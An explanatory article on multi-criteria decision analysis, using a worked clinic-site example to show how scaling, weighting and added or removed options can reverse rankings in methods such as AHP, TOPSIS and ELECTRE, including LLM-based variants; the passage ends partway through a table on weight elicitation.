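# How AI rankings of options can misrepresent the values behind human decisions

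## How a decision aid turns options into a ranking

A decision aid is a procedure, now usually software, that helps someone choose among options by comparing them on multiple criteria. The options might be sites for a clinic, treatments for a patient or applicants for a grant, and the criteria might include cost, safety or distance. The aid scores each option on each criterion, then combines the scores to rank the options. The field of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) studies how to do this, and its standard methods are decades older than the language models that now carry out parts of the work.

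Such a list always mixes facts with values. Ranking two clinic sites requires facts, such as how many people live near each one, and a value judgment about how many fewer people nearby would be acceptable in exchange for a sounder building. The arithmetic includes that judgment whether or not anyone has thought about it. So even a flawless calculation can produce a ranking that the people behind the decision would reject.

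### From criteria to a ranked list

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook mainly for the British public sector, breaks the work into steps. Someone first lists the options and chooses the criteria, which should describe what people need rather than a means of getting it. For a training centre, "training capacity" is a better criterion than "number of trainers", which is a bad one because hiring trainers is only one way to add capacity. The analyst then fills in a table with a row for each option and a column for each criterion, using evidence where it exists and subject experts where it doesn't. The handbook advises against relying for these figures on the people whose preferences the analysis will represent, which helps keep facts separate from preferences.

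The finished table may already rank some pairs of options. If one option matches or beats another on every criterion and beats it on at least one, the second is a dominated option, and no sensible set of values would put it ahead. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, call dominance the only objective information in such a table. But dominance leaves many pairs undecided, and every later step adds somebody's preferences.

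Residents and building quality have no common unit, so the aid needs a value function for each criterion, a rule that turns raw performance into a score, usually from 0 to 1. The simplest is min-max scaling:

v = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

Here x is the option's raw figure, and "worst" and "best" are the least and most desirable figures among the options. The difference between them is the criterion's range. The best option scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the rest score in proportion to how far their figures are from the worst.

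Min-max scaling assumes that equal increases are equally valuable, but in the handbook's example of a crisis response service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. A score of 0 means only that an option is the lowest of those on the list, and it may still be a decent option.

The next step is to give each criterion a weight, a number that sets how much a move from worst to best on that criterion counts compared with the same move on another. People who supply weights often mistake them for ratings of how important each criterion sounds in general. Weights usually add up to 1.

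An aggregation rule then combines the separate judgments into one ranking. The standard one is the weighted sum:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is the score of option a on criterion i and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. The aid multiplies, adds, and sorts the options by their totals. A good score on one criterion can make up for a poor score on another.

Finally, a reviewer sees the ranking and may accept, change or reject it. A British government note of May 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends a "sense check" at this stage, in which the group that supplied the scores considers whether the order looks right, followed by a test of how the results change with different weights. The note's worked example shows why that test is useful. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent on four criteria, one option totals 85 and its closest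 rival 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent, the first option drops to 82.5 and the rival rises to 83. A group that had started with the second set of weights would have ranked the rival first, probably without noticing that the result depended on the weights.

### Three clinic sites

Suppose a health authority is comparing three possible sites for a new clinic on two criteria, reach (in tens of thousands of residents served) and building condition (in points out of 10).

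| Site | Reach | Building condition | Reach score | Building score | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reach runs from 2 to 8, a range of 6, so B's figure of 5 becomes (5 − 2)/6 = 0.5. Building condition runs from 3 to 6, so A's figure of 4 becomes (4 − 3)/3, or about 0.33. With a weight of 0.5 on each criterion, B ranks first.

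Site C is a dominated option, and the facts alone put it last. The choice between A and B depends on values. Equal weights set a specific exchange rate between reach and building condition, even though they look neutral. The whole range of reach (60,000 residents) counts the same as the whole range of building condition (3 points), so one building point is worth 20,000 residents. B serves 30,000 fewer people than A but has 2 more building points, worth 40,000 residents at that rate, so B wins. If the authority thought a point was worth less than 15,000 residents, A should win. This is equivalent to giving reach more than 4/7 (about 0.57) of the total weight.

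The figure of 20,000 came from the scaling, and nobody at the authority chose it. The scaling depends on site C, which is at the bottom of both ranges. This dependence can cause rank reversal, in which the order of two options changes because of something that should not affect their comparison.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, gets the numbers differently. It derives weights and scores from judgments of how many times better one item is than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Saaty's *How To Make A Decision* applies AHP to a Pennsylvania hospital planning its care for terminally ill patients. The planners compared three kinds of benefit two at a time. They judged benefits to patients 3 times as important as benefits to the institution and 5 times as important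 as benefits to society, and institutional benefits 3 times as important as societal ones.

These judgments go into a square matrix A, where the entry aᵢⱼ is the importance of item i relative to item j and the mirror entry is its reciprocal. The weights are the vector w that solves

A w = λₘₐₓ w

where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. In other words, w is the principal eigenvector, rescaled to add up to 1. The reasoning, as Saaty (1991), in *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, lays it out, starts from a perfectly consistent judge. For such a judge every entry would equal the ratio wᵢ/wⱼ exactly, and λₘₐₓ would equal n, the number of items. Real judgments stray from this, λₘₐₓ rises above n, and the eigenvector serves as an estimate of the underlying weights. For the hospital it gives 0.64 for patients, 0.26 for the institution and 0.11 for society.

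The planners' judgments were slightly inconsistent. If patient benefits are 3 times as important as institutional benefits and 5 times as important as societal benefits, then institutional benefits should be 5/3 as important as societal ones, but the planners had put down 3. The consistency ratio measures the degree of inconsistency. Here λₘₐₓ is about 3.039, so the consistency index, (λₘₐₓ − n)/(n − 1), is about 0.019. Dividing by 0.58, the average index for random three-by-three matrices, gives a ratio of 0.033. This is below the usual limit of 0.1, above which Saaty wants people to revise their judgments. The same pairwise procedure can supply each option's score on each criterion, after which AHP also takes a weighted sum.

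A low ratio means that the judgments are largely consistent with one another, but a planner who had the priorities exactly backwards could still be perfectly consistent. Saaty himself warned that "greater consistency does not imply greater accuracy". AHP also treats every judgment as an exact number. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason for versions of the method that allow for uncertainty.

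### Where AI enters

AI can take over any of these steps. A language model might read planning documents and fill in the measurements while people set the weights. It might also supply the weights. Or someone might paste in the three sites and ask for a ranking. There may then be no explicit scores or weights to inspect, and the model may rank the sites differently if asked again.

Some systems keep the explicit structure of AHP but use language models to carry out nearly all the steps. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a collection of documents about the decision. Software groups the paragraphs by meaning into a tree, and a language model names the branches, which become the criteria. Several "expert" agents (instances of the model with different roles) each fill in a comparison matrix, and the software averages the matrices. A "leader" agent adds constraints, such as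 requiring one criterion to weigh at least three times as much as another, and an optimiser finds the weights that fit the averaged matrix as closely as the constraints permit. The model then scores each option from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and a weighted sum of these scores produces the ranking.

Wu and colleagues tried this on six shortlists, each of 20 films, hotels or beers. On five of them, the top of the ranking matched the reference quality levels better than it did with two rival AHP systems. In a separate consistency test, every comparison matrix from their method met the 0.1 limit, even with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. With that model, only 71 percent of the matrices from a simpler single-model system met the limit.

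The consistency result is less impressive than it seems, because an optimiser that searches for consistent weights will find them however poor the original judgments were. More important, the method doesn't require any person's preferences. A user can set the size of the tree, but the weights come from the documents and the agents. That is probably fine for beer, but the documents about a clinic might all be reports by the planning department that already favours one of the sites.

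Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) divide the work similarly in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, with one agent for the criteria, one for the pairwise weights, and one that scores the options and explains the choice. They tested it on legal questions, such as how distinctive a trademark is, that law students had also worked through by hand using AHP. The pairwise method was hard for the students too. Although an MCDA expert had trained them, the researchers discarded 12 of 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

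GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3 percent with ordinary prompts to 81.7 percent with an automatically generated team of agents, while Mistral-7B's fell from 68.3 to 36.7 percent with a hand-built team. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the drop is probably weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting finding is that a model can apparently name the criteria that people would name and still come to a different decision. Another language model compared GPT-4o-mini's criteria with the students' and judged them closest in 40 of 75 cases when GPT-4o-mini went through AHP in separate turns, against 13 when it followed a single long AHP instruction. Yet its final decisions matched the students' 80 percent of the time with the single instruction and only 61 percent with separate turns.

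Han and colleagues' weighting agent averages normalised entries of the matrix instead of computing the eigenvector. For the hospital's judgments, the averaging shortcut that Saaty describes barely changes the result (0.63, 0.26 and 0.11). But Saaty advises against such approximations for important decisions, because even a close approximation can change the order of the options.

Unlike the choice of a clinic site, a trademark question also has an accepted answer. High accuracy on the legal questions is decent evidence that a system can reason through criteria, but much weaker evidence that the weights it gives them reflect any person's values.

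### What a faithful score would be

We call a score faithful if its ranking matches the trade-offs that the people it is meant to represent would endorse on reflection. Reflection matters because the health authority might accept equal weights at first, then object on learning that they treat one building point as equivalent to 20,000 residents.

The ranking of the clinic sites can be wrong because a fact is wrong. If site B serves 35,000 residents rather than 50,000, its reach score falls to 0.25 and its total to 0.625, and A should lead. The weights can also be wrong. Even if everyone agrees on the figures, A should lead if the authority would give up only 10,000 residents for a building point. Or the method of combining the scores may be wrong. Perhaps the authority would never open a clinic in a building that scores below 5, however many people lived nearby. Then A is ruled out, and B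 leads at equal weights only by luck, because a weight of 0.6 on reach would put A ahead, 0.73 to 0.70.

These failures need different repairs. Better data will not fix a wrong weight, and more questions about weights will not help when an authority has a minimum standard in mind and no rate at which it would trade one criterion for another. A reviewer who sees only "B 0.75, A 0.67" cannot tell which problem, if any, is present.

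All this assumes that the authority already has preferences for the score to match, which some decision analysts doubt. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe two schools. One assumes an ideally rational decision maker and looks for the objectively best recommendation. The other, whose members prefer the name "decision aiding", assumes that the person has no preferences about the options beforehand and that the analysis helps to form them. Machine learning methods that infer preferences from data typically rest on the opposite assumption, that a ground truth underlies the data.

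Good experimental evidence supports the doubters. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews studies in which people chose between two bets and also set a selling price on each. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order, but in one study at a Las Vegas casino, 87 percent of those who chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one then put the higher price on the bet they had turned down.

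*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment that comes even closer to the problem of weights. People judged how many times worse or better a death from a given cause was than a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for some of them and $10,000 for others. Their answers were almost the same under both standards. A death from alcohol came out at 0.91 times the million-dollar standard and 0.89 times the ten-thousand-dollar one, so the implied dollar values differed about a hundredfold. The paper concludes that people who design such surveys should think of themselves as constructing a defensible value rather than uncovering an existing one.

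Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' answers correlated at 0.94, so people had a fairly stable sense of which deaths were worse. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people have no preferences. They seem to have lacked a rate of exchange between deaths and dollars, which is what a weight is. If the constructive view is right, it matters most at the weighting step. A faithful score would have to rest on trade-offs that the authority would stand by after working through them with the consequences in view, because the authority would have had no complete ranking beforehand for the score to copy. Two careful groups might do that and disagree about A and B without either having made a mistake, though both would rank Site C last.

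## How adding or removing an option can reverse a ranking

The order of sites A and B depended on site C, which could never have won. The operational researchers Valerie Belton and Tony Gear gave the standard demonstration that such dependence can reverse a ranking. In 1983 they showed that adding an exact copy of one option could change which option AHP ranked first.

### A copy that changes the winner

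Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, work through a version of Belton and Gear's example that uses direct scores instead of pairwise comparisons. Three options A, B and C (unrelated to the clinic sites) are scored from 1 to 10 on three equally weighted criteria. A scores 1, 9 and 8, B scores 9, 1 and 9, and C scores 1 on all three. In its original form, the "distributive mode", AHP divides each score by the total for that criterion, so that the scores on each criterion add up to 1.

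| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/11 | 9/11 | 8/18 | 0.45 |
| B | 9/11 | 1/11 | 9/18 | 0.47 |
| C | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/18 | 0.08 |

B wins narrowly. Adding a fourth option identical to B raises the column totals from 11, 11 and 18 to 20, 12 and 27, and changes every score.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
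| A | 1/20 | 9/12 | 8/27 | 0.37 |
| B | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |
| Copy of B | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |
| C | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/27 | 0.06 |

A now leads by a wide margin, although nobody has changed a judgment about A, B or the weights.

The ranking reverses because adding the copy changes how much a point on each criterion is worth. In the raw scores, B beats A by 8 points on criterion 1 and by 1 point on criterion 3, while A beats B by 8 points on criterion 2. In the first table, a point on criterion 1 is worth the same as a point on criterion 2, so the two 8-point differences cancel and criterion 3 decides. The copy adds 9 points to the total for criterion 1 and only 1 point to the total for criterion 2. Once the scores are divided by these totals, a point on criterion 1 is worth 60 percent of a point on criterion 2 (1/20 against 1/12), so A's advantage on criterion 2 outweighs B's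 advantages on criteria 1 and 3.

An added option can change a ranking even if it isn't a copy of an existing one. In *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, Schoner (1991) starts with a tie between A, which scores 1/4 and 3/4 on two equally weighted criteria, and B, which scores 3/4 and 1/4. He then adds an option that B dominates, two thirds as good as B on the first criterion and equal to it on the second. A now scores 23/60 and B scores 21/60.

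### A derelict fourth clinic site

The clinic ranking can also reverse, even though it uses min-max scaling instead of column totals. Suppose the authority adds site D, which would serve 30,000 residents from a building that scores 0. D is a dominated option because sites A and B each beat it on both criteria.

| Site | Reach | Building condition | Reach score | Building score | Total without D | Total with D |
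|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | – | 0.08 |

Adding site D leaves the range of reach at 6 but doubles the range of building condition from 3 to 6. Site A's building score therefore rises from (4 − 3)/3 to (4 − 0)/6, or from 0.33 to 0.67. Site B already had the best building and stays at 1, so A takes the lead overall.

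With min-max scaling, one extra unit on a criterion adds w/R to an option's total, where w is the criterion's weight and R is its range. Before D was added, a building point added 0.5/3 and a unit of reach (10,000 residents) added 0.5/6, so a building point was worth 20,000 residents. With D on the list, both add 0.5/6, so a building point is worth 10,000 residents. B wins only if a building point is worth more than 15,000 residents.

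So the weights stayed at 0.5 while their meaning changed. Going from worst to best on building condition used to mean going from 3 to 6. It now means going from 0 to 6, a bigger improvement that deserves more weight. To keep the old trade-off, the authority can multiply each weight by the factor by which its range grew (1 for reach, 2 for building condition) and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives 1/3 for reach and 2/3 for building condition, and B leads again, 0.83 to 0.78. The software doesn't require this correction, and people seldom make it unprompted.

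Adding any site with a building score below 2 and a reach between those of C and A would put A ahead. An official who wanted A to rank first could nominate a derelict building that meets both conditions.

Removing an option can matter just as much. B originally led only because C was on the list. If the authority drops C and never considers D, A scores 1 on reach and 0 on building condition, B scores the reverse, and at equal weights each totals 0.5. They would tie even if A served a million more people than B, because min-max scaling gives the better of two options 1 and the worse 0, however large the gap.

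Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, explain AHP's reversals the same way. Each time AHP rescales a column, it changes the unit in which the column measures value, so the old weights no longer fit. In their example, one option leads another by 0.523 to 0.477 but trails it by 0.321 to 0.346 after a new option is added. Multiplying each criterion's weight by the factor by which its column total grew puts the first option back ahead of the second, by exactly the original ratio of 1.096. The same correction puts B back ahead of A in Ishizaka and Siraj's example, 0.32 to 0.31.

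### Reversals from inconsistent judgments

Some reversals have nothing to do with weights, so adjusting the weights cannot repair them. Ishizaka and Siraj describe a single matrix of pairwise judgments on five options, a to e. The judge rates b twice as good as a, and a 4 times as good as e, which implies that b is 8 times as good as e. But the judge rates b and e equal. AHP combines all the judgments into a ranking that puts option a first, 0.341 to 0.313. Deleting e removes the conflicting judgments, and b then leads, 0.421 to 0.344.

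The consistency ratio of the full matrix is 0.07, below Saaty's limit of 0.1. The ratio is an average over the whole matrix, so it can be low even when three options conflict sharply. Ishizaka and Siraj propose software that warns people of such a conflict as they enter their judgments. This seems better than correcting the matrix for them afterwards, since only they can know which judgment was wrong.

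Inconsistency can also make a ranking depend on how strongly people express their preferences. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) take an example from a NASA manual in which astronauts compared features of a planned lunar station. The astronauts marked only which of two features was more important, and the manual turned each mark into the number 2. When six of the features are ranked, trash removal ranks above a room table if the number is 2 or 3 and below it if the number is 4 or more, even though the astronauts' preferences are the same. When Mazurek and Calvo computed the weights as geometric means of the rows, a common substitute for the eigenvector, the two features tied at every value.

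### TOPSIS, PROMETHEE and ELECTRE

Other methods do different arithmetic, but most still use the list of options as a measuring stick. TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, ranks options by distance. It constructs an imaginary ideal option from the best weighted score on each criterion and an imaginary anti-ideal option from the worst. If S⁺ is an option's distance from the ideal and S⁻ its distance from the anti-ideal, its closeness is

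C = S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻)

and the option with the highest closeness ranks first. A new entry can move either imaginary option or change the scale on which the method measures distance. With the clinic's min-max scores and equal weights, TOPSIS puts B ahead of A, 0.69 to 0.61. With site D on the list, A leads, 0.78 to 0.69.

A very good new option can reverse a ranking, just as a very bad one can. Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, show that under min-max scaling, a new option that sets a new best figure on one criterion multiplies every older option's score on that criterion by the same factor below 1. The older options then differ less on that criterion, while their scores on the others stay the same. Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, give an example with four fighter aircraft, in which the third beats the fourth by 0.3800 to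 0.3776. The order stays the same when they add a fifth aircraft that sets no new best figure on any criterion. But when they raise the fifth aircraft's figure on the second criterion to more than 1.2 times the old best, the fourth aircraft ranks ahead of the third.

Their analysis changes the best figure on a single criterion. In that case, the higher-ranked option in a pair can fall behind the other only if it is the better of the two on that criterion, and mainly when the two are almost level. No new option can reverse a pair in which one option dominates the other. Reversals are therefore less worrying for clear-cut decisions, but people tend to use decision aids when the choice is close.

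PROMETHEE is an outranking method, which means it compares options in pairs. It ranks each option by its wins minus its losses against all the others. In its simplest form, any advantage on a criterion counts as a full win on that criterion. Sites A and B then win one criterion each against the other and beat C on both, so they tie at equal weights. Adding site D changes nothing, because A and B also beat it on both criteria. But suppose the authority adds a site with slightly more reach than B and a worse building than A. Site A beats it on both criteria and B beats it on only one, so A moves into the lead. Whether a particular new option changes the ranking can therefore depend on the method.

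In ELECTRE, the oldest family of outranking methods, option a outranks option b if there is enough support for the claim that a is at least as good as b, and no strong objection to it. In ELECTRE II, support is the share of the total weight on criteria where a at least equals b. The objection is the largest margin by which b beats a, divided by the largest difference the method finds between options. If support is high and the objection is low, a "strongly outranks" b, and looser thresholds define weak outranking. The method then orders the options by which others they outrank and which outrank them.

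In *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) examined a real choice among five locations for a wastewater plant in Ireland. Location 2 alone ranked first. When they made location 3, which had ranked third, one point worse on each of the seven criteria, locations 2 and 5 tied for first.

A simpler case from Wang and Triantaphyllou shows how this can happen. Suppose the leader strongly outranks a poor third option, the runner-up only weakly outranks it, and a direct comparison doesn't separate the leader from the runner-up. The leader is ahead only because it outranks the third option more strongly. If the third option is made worse, the runner-up also strongly outranks it, and the top two become level even though neither has changed. Wang and Triantaphyllou warn that people could manipulate a ranking in this way.

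### Three tests and an audit

To find out how common such behaviour is, Wang and Triantaphyllou apply three tests that need no knowledge of the correct ranking.

1. If a worse option replaces one that did not win, the winner should stay the same.
2. If the same method ranks the options two at a time, the results should be transitive. When A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C.
3. Those two-at-a-time results, put back together, should give the same ranking as the whole list did.

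The clinic ranking fails the first test. If site C's building score drops from 3 to 1, A overtakes B, 0.80 to 0.75. It also fails the third, because A and B tie when compared as a pair, but B leads when all three sites are ranked. It passes the second only because a tie is not a cycle. With three or more criteria, min-max scaling can produce cycles, since each comparison of two options counts only which one is better on each criterion, not by how much.

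Wang and Triantaphyllou found that ELECTRE II and ELECTRE III failed all three tests. They simulated 10,000 random problems for each combination of size and method, and failures of the first two tests generally became more common as the number of options grew. However, random problems may not resemble real ones, and for years no general software existed for running the tests on published work.

For *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) wrote such software and used it on 27 worked examples from 20 published methods, including TOPSIS. They copied each example's scaling and settings as closely as they could.

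| Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Winner survives when another option gets worse | 96.3% (26 of 27) | 3.7% |
| Two-at-a-time results are transitive | 85.2% (23 of 27) | 14.8% |
| Rebuilt ranking matches the original | 51.9% (14 of 27) | 48.1% |

Any example that fails the second test also fails the third, so four of the 13 failures on the third test come from cycles. In the other nine, the pairwise rankings were transitive but still disagreed with the full ranking. Cabral and colleagues attribute most of these nine failures to the same cause as in the clinic example, which is that the method calculates scaling constants or ideal points from every option on the list.

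One of their longer examples shows why passing a single test is not enough. They used TOPSIS to rank nine cryptocurrencies on six measures of return and risk. Bitcoin came first and stayed there no matter how the software worsened the others. But below Bitcoin, BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ether, and Ether beat BNB. The same cycle appeared whether they calculated the measures over 7 days or 15. The cycle wouldn't matter to a buyer who wanted only the top currency, but if the buyer wanted the top two, the second choice would depend on which currencies were in the comparison.

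The 96.3 percent figure is probably the least reliable of the three. The software worsens an option only by amounts comparable to the gaps between neighbouring options, and a new option as bad as site D can fall far outside that range. Wang and Triantaphyllou similarly note that passing their version of the test once does not mean the winner would stay first after a harsher change. The 48.1 percent figure, by contrast, overstates harm because it counts a swap between the last two places as a failure. Both figures come from a small set of examples that inventors of methods chose to showcase their work, so they are poor estimates of the rate in everyday use. But the problem is unlikely to be rare if almost half of these examples depend on which other options are included.

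### When a reversal is reasonable

In 1990 the decision analyst James Dyer argued that AHP was flawed because "the rankings produced by this procedure are arbitrary". Mazurek and Calvo describe his objection as an appeal to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this principle, familiar from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, a preference between two options should not depend on a third. Dyer's remedy was to make the weights and the scores refer to the same range of values, the correction that returned site B to first place.

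Saaty rejected the principle itself. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he argues that options have no rank on their own and that people construct one by comparing them, so a new option may rightly change the ranking. His best-known example comes from the psychologists Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley. A woman in a small town is choosing between two hats. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of one, she buys the other because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

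Her choice is sensible, but it doesn't justify the arithmetic in Belton and Gear's example. In Saaty's calculation, the criteria are style and rareness. At first the hats are equally rare, and hat A ranks first on style. After the copy of A appears, Saaty enters a new judgment that hat B is 6 times as good as A on rareness, and B ranks first. The order changes because hat A has become less rare, whereas in Belton and Gear's example it changes even though every judgment stays the same.

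Schoner replies that if scarcity matters, it should be listed openly as a criterion. Otherwise the method penalises options for being alike even when likeness is irrelevant. He imagines someone choosing a summer activity who prefers tennis to golf. She then hears about hiking and rates it equal to tennis for enjoyment and exercise. AHP may now recommend golf, although she would rather play tennis or go hiking.

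Scarcity also matters when the decision is about choosing a group. In an example Saaty borrows from Ernest Forman, a company values Jack above Susan because he has computer skills it badly needs, even though she is better at everything else. Once it hires John, who also has those skills, Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. This is a good argument against treating a ranking of individuals as a plan for building a team, but it doesn't apply when the authority will choose only one clinic site from a list.

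New options can also carry information. In a story by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak because he doubts the kitchen is good. The waiter then tells him that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner hates both, but he takes them as a sign of a good restaurant and switches to steak. Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, counts this reversal as justified because the diner has learned something about the steak. Zalkind considers a reversal unjustified when the method changes the order even though people had the chance to revise their judgments and changed none of them.

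Schoner distinguishes the two by taking the new option away again. If the waiter returns to say the frogs' legs have run out, the diner still has reason to trust the steak. If site D drops off the authority's list, B returns to first place, so nobody had learned anything from D. Visiting a derelict building could have persuaded the authority's members that they had been too relaxed about building condition, but they would then want to give condition more weight, and the automatic change in the trade-off gave it less.

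Another of Saaty's examples does hold every judgment fixed. Product A is better made than B, but B is more attractively priced, and with equal weights A leads, 0.54 to 0.46. He then adds product C, which matches A's quality at a price half as attractive. B now leads A, 0.38 to 0.34, which Saaty attributes to C making A look overpriced. But earlier in the same paper, he reports that sellers introduce a $1,000 model so that a similar $300 one will look like good value beside one at $150. In that case the expensive lookalike helps the product it resembles, whereas in his calculation it hurts it. Shoppers may well behave in both ways in different circumstances, but the formula does not distinguish between those circumstances. Even if it did, shoppers' reactions to a decoy would be a poor basis for deciding where to put a clinic.

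### Keeping the order fixed

Defenders of AHP added a version that preserves rank in many cases. This "ideal mode" divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of the column total. In Ishizaka and Siraj's example, it gives B 0.70 and A 0.67, and adding a copy of B changes neither figure because the best score on each criterion stays the same. Ishizaka and Siraj repeat the usual advice to use the ideal mode when options may be added or removed and should not affect one another, and the distributive mode when the list is closed or such effects are welcome. Leading AHP software offers both modes and leaves the choice to users, who need to understand the difference to choose well.

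This protection can fail when a new option has the best score yet on some criterion, because that changes the scale. Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas published an example of this in 1984, and Belton and Gear replied that the weights should then change too. In the clinic example, the ideal mode with equal weights puts A slightly ahead of B, 0.83 to 0.81, with or without site D. Adding a site that would serve 160,000 residents but has a building score of 0 puts B ahead of A, 0.66 to 0.58.

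Stability is also no guarantee of a faithful score. Each scaling rule turns "equal weights" into a different rate of exchange.

| Scaling rule, equal weights | Value of one building point without D | Value of one building point with D | Leader without D | Leader with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 20,000 residents | 10,000 residents | B | A |
| Divide by column total | about 11,500 | about 13,800 | A | A |
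| Divide by best score | about 13,300 | about 13,300 | A | A |

Including Site D lowers the value of a building point under min-max scaling and raises it under column totals. Dividing by the best score keeps the rate steady, but nobody at the authority chose either 13,300 residents or 20,000.

Multiplying an option's scores together avoids the scaling problem, because rescaling a criterion multiplies every option's result by the same factor. But multiplication also favors options with balanced scores. Ishizaka and Siraj give the example of someone who likes apples and pears equally. Multiplication ranks 5 apples and 4 pears (20) above 15 apples and 1 pear (15), even though the second option has 7 more pieces of fruit.

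A more direct solution is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the options. Shih and colleagues recommend this for TOPSIS, where a fixed ideal and anti-ideal remove the reversals altogether. The clinic authority could measure building condition from 0 to 10 and reach from 0 to 100,000 residents. If its members thought a building point was worth 20,000 residents, they would give building condition a weight of 2/3 on those scales. B would then lead A by 0.57 to 0.53, and no other site within the limits could change their order. Someone still has to choose the limits and set weights to suit them, which forces the authority to discuss how many residents a building point is worth. When a language model ranks a list directly, there may be no scale to fix, and its ranking may still depend on which options are listed.

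### If there is no true ranking

The discussion so far assumes that a reversal replaces a better-founded ranking with a worse one. Figueira and Roy (2009) questioned that assumption for ELECTRE in their reply to Wang and Triantaphyllou, *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"*. Roy created ELECTRE, and *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* places the methods within the constructivist school, which holds that analysis helps to form preferences. Cabral and colleagues summarise the reply as arguing that there is no true ranking for the method to miss. Purely ordinal data give little information about how far apart the options are, and an unstable ranking reflects this. *Graphical interpretation of outranking principles* makes a related argument about ELECTRE I, an early version. It treats claims of rank reversal in ELECTRE I as a misreading,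 because "a outranks b" does not mean "a is preferred to b".

This defence is fair when the options are close. If the points for building condition are a surveyor's rough grades, the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 5 to 6, and the data may not be enough to tell whether A or B is better. The Irish example fits reasonably well, since a narrow win there became a tie. In such cases, an honest output would show the leading options as tied or incomparable, which ELECTRE can do. The defence is weaker when a reviewer sees a strict order from first to last, because that order implies more confidence than the method's own defenders claim.

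The argument also does not apply to trade-offs that people have deliberately settled. If the authority has worked through the consequences and decided that one building point is worth 20,000 residents, B should rank first whether or not D is on the list, even if the authority constructed that preference only last week. A method that ranks A first is then wrong. If the authority has never considered the exchange rate, B's original lead had no better basis than A's later one. Changing the weights to 1/3 and 2/3 would then restore the original order without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

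## How criteria weights are elicited and why they shift

The clinic authority would have reason to believe in weights of 1/3 and 2/3 if it had reached them by thinking about what it would give up for a better building. To get such weights, an analyst has to ask the authority's members questions and turn their answers into numbers, which decision analysts call elicitation. In theory, the various methods all measure the same thing, but people often give different weights when the question is worded differently, and sometimes when they answer the same question on a different date.

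### Three questions about the same weight

In direct rating, the analyst asks people how important each criterion is, often by having them divide 100 points among the criteria. In a common variant, SMART (Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique), people give the least important criterion 10 points and score the others upwards from there.

In swing weighting, people compare improvements instead. The analyst describes an imaginary option that is at the worst level on every criterion and asks which criterion people would most like to move to its best level. That move gets 100 points. People then pick the next most valuable move, give it up to 100 points, and continue until every criterion has a number. Each criterion's weight is its number divided by the total. In the clinic example, the imaginary option matches site C, which is worst on both criteria.

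Trade-off weighting does without points. People compare two imaginary options that differ on two criteria and adjust one figure until they like both options equally. Suppose one site serves 20,000 residents from a building that scores 6, and another has a building that scores only 3. How many residents would the second site have to serve to be just as good? If the authority says 50,000, then going halfway along the range of reach is worth as much as going the whole way along the range of building condition. With straight-line value functions,

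w(building) × 1 = w(reach) × 0.5

and because the weights add up to 1, reach gets 2/3 and building condition 1/3. When there are more criteria, the analyst pairs one reference criterion with each of the others, which gives enough equations to solve for all the weights.

Each method has its own version of the 4/7 threshold, the weight on reach above which site A overtakes site B.

| Method | Question for the authority | Answer at which A and B tie |
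|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How would you divide 100 points between reach and building condition? | 57 for reach, 43 for building condition |
| Swing weighting | If going from 20,000 to 80,000 residents is worth 100 points, how many is going from a building score of 3 to 6 worth? | 75 |
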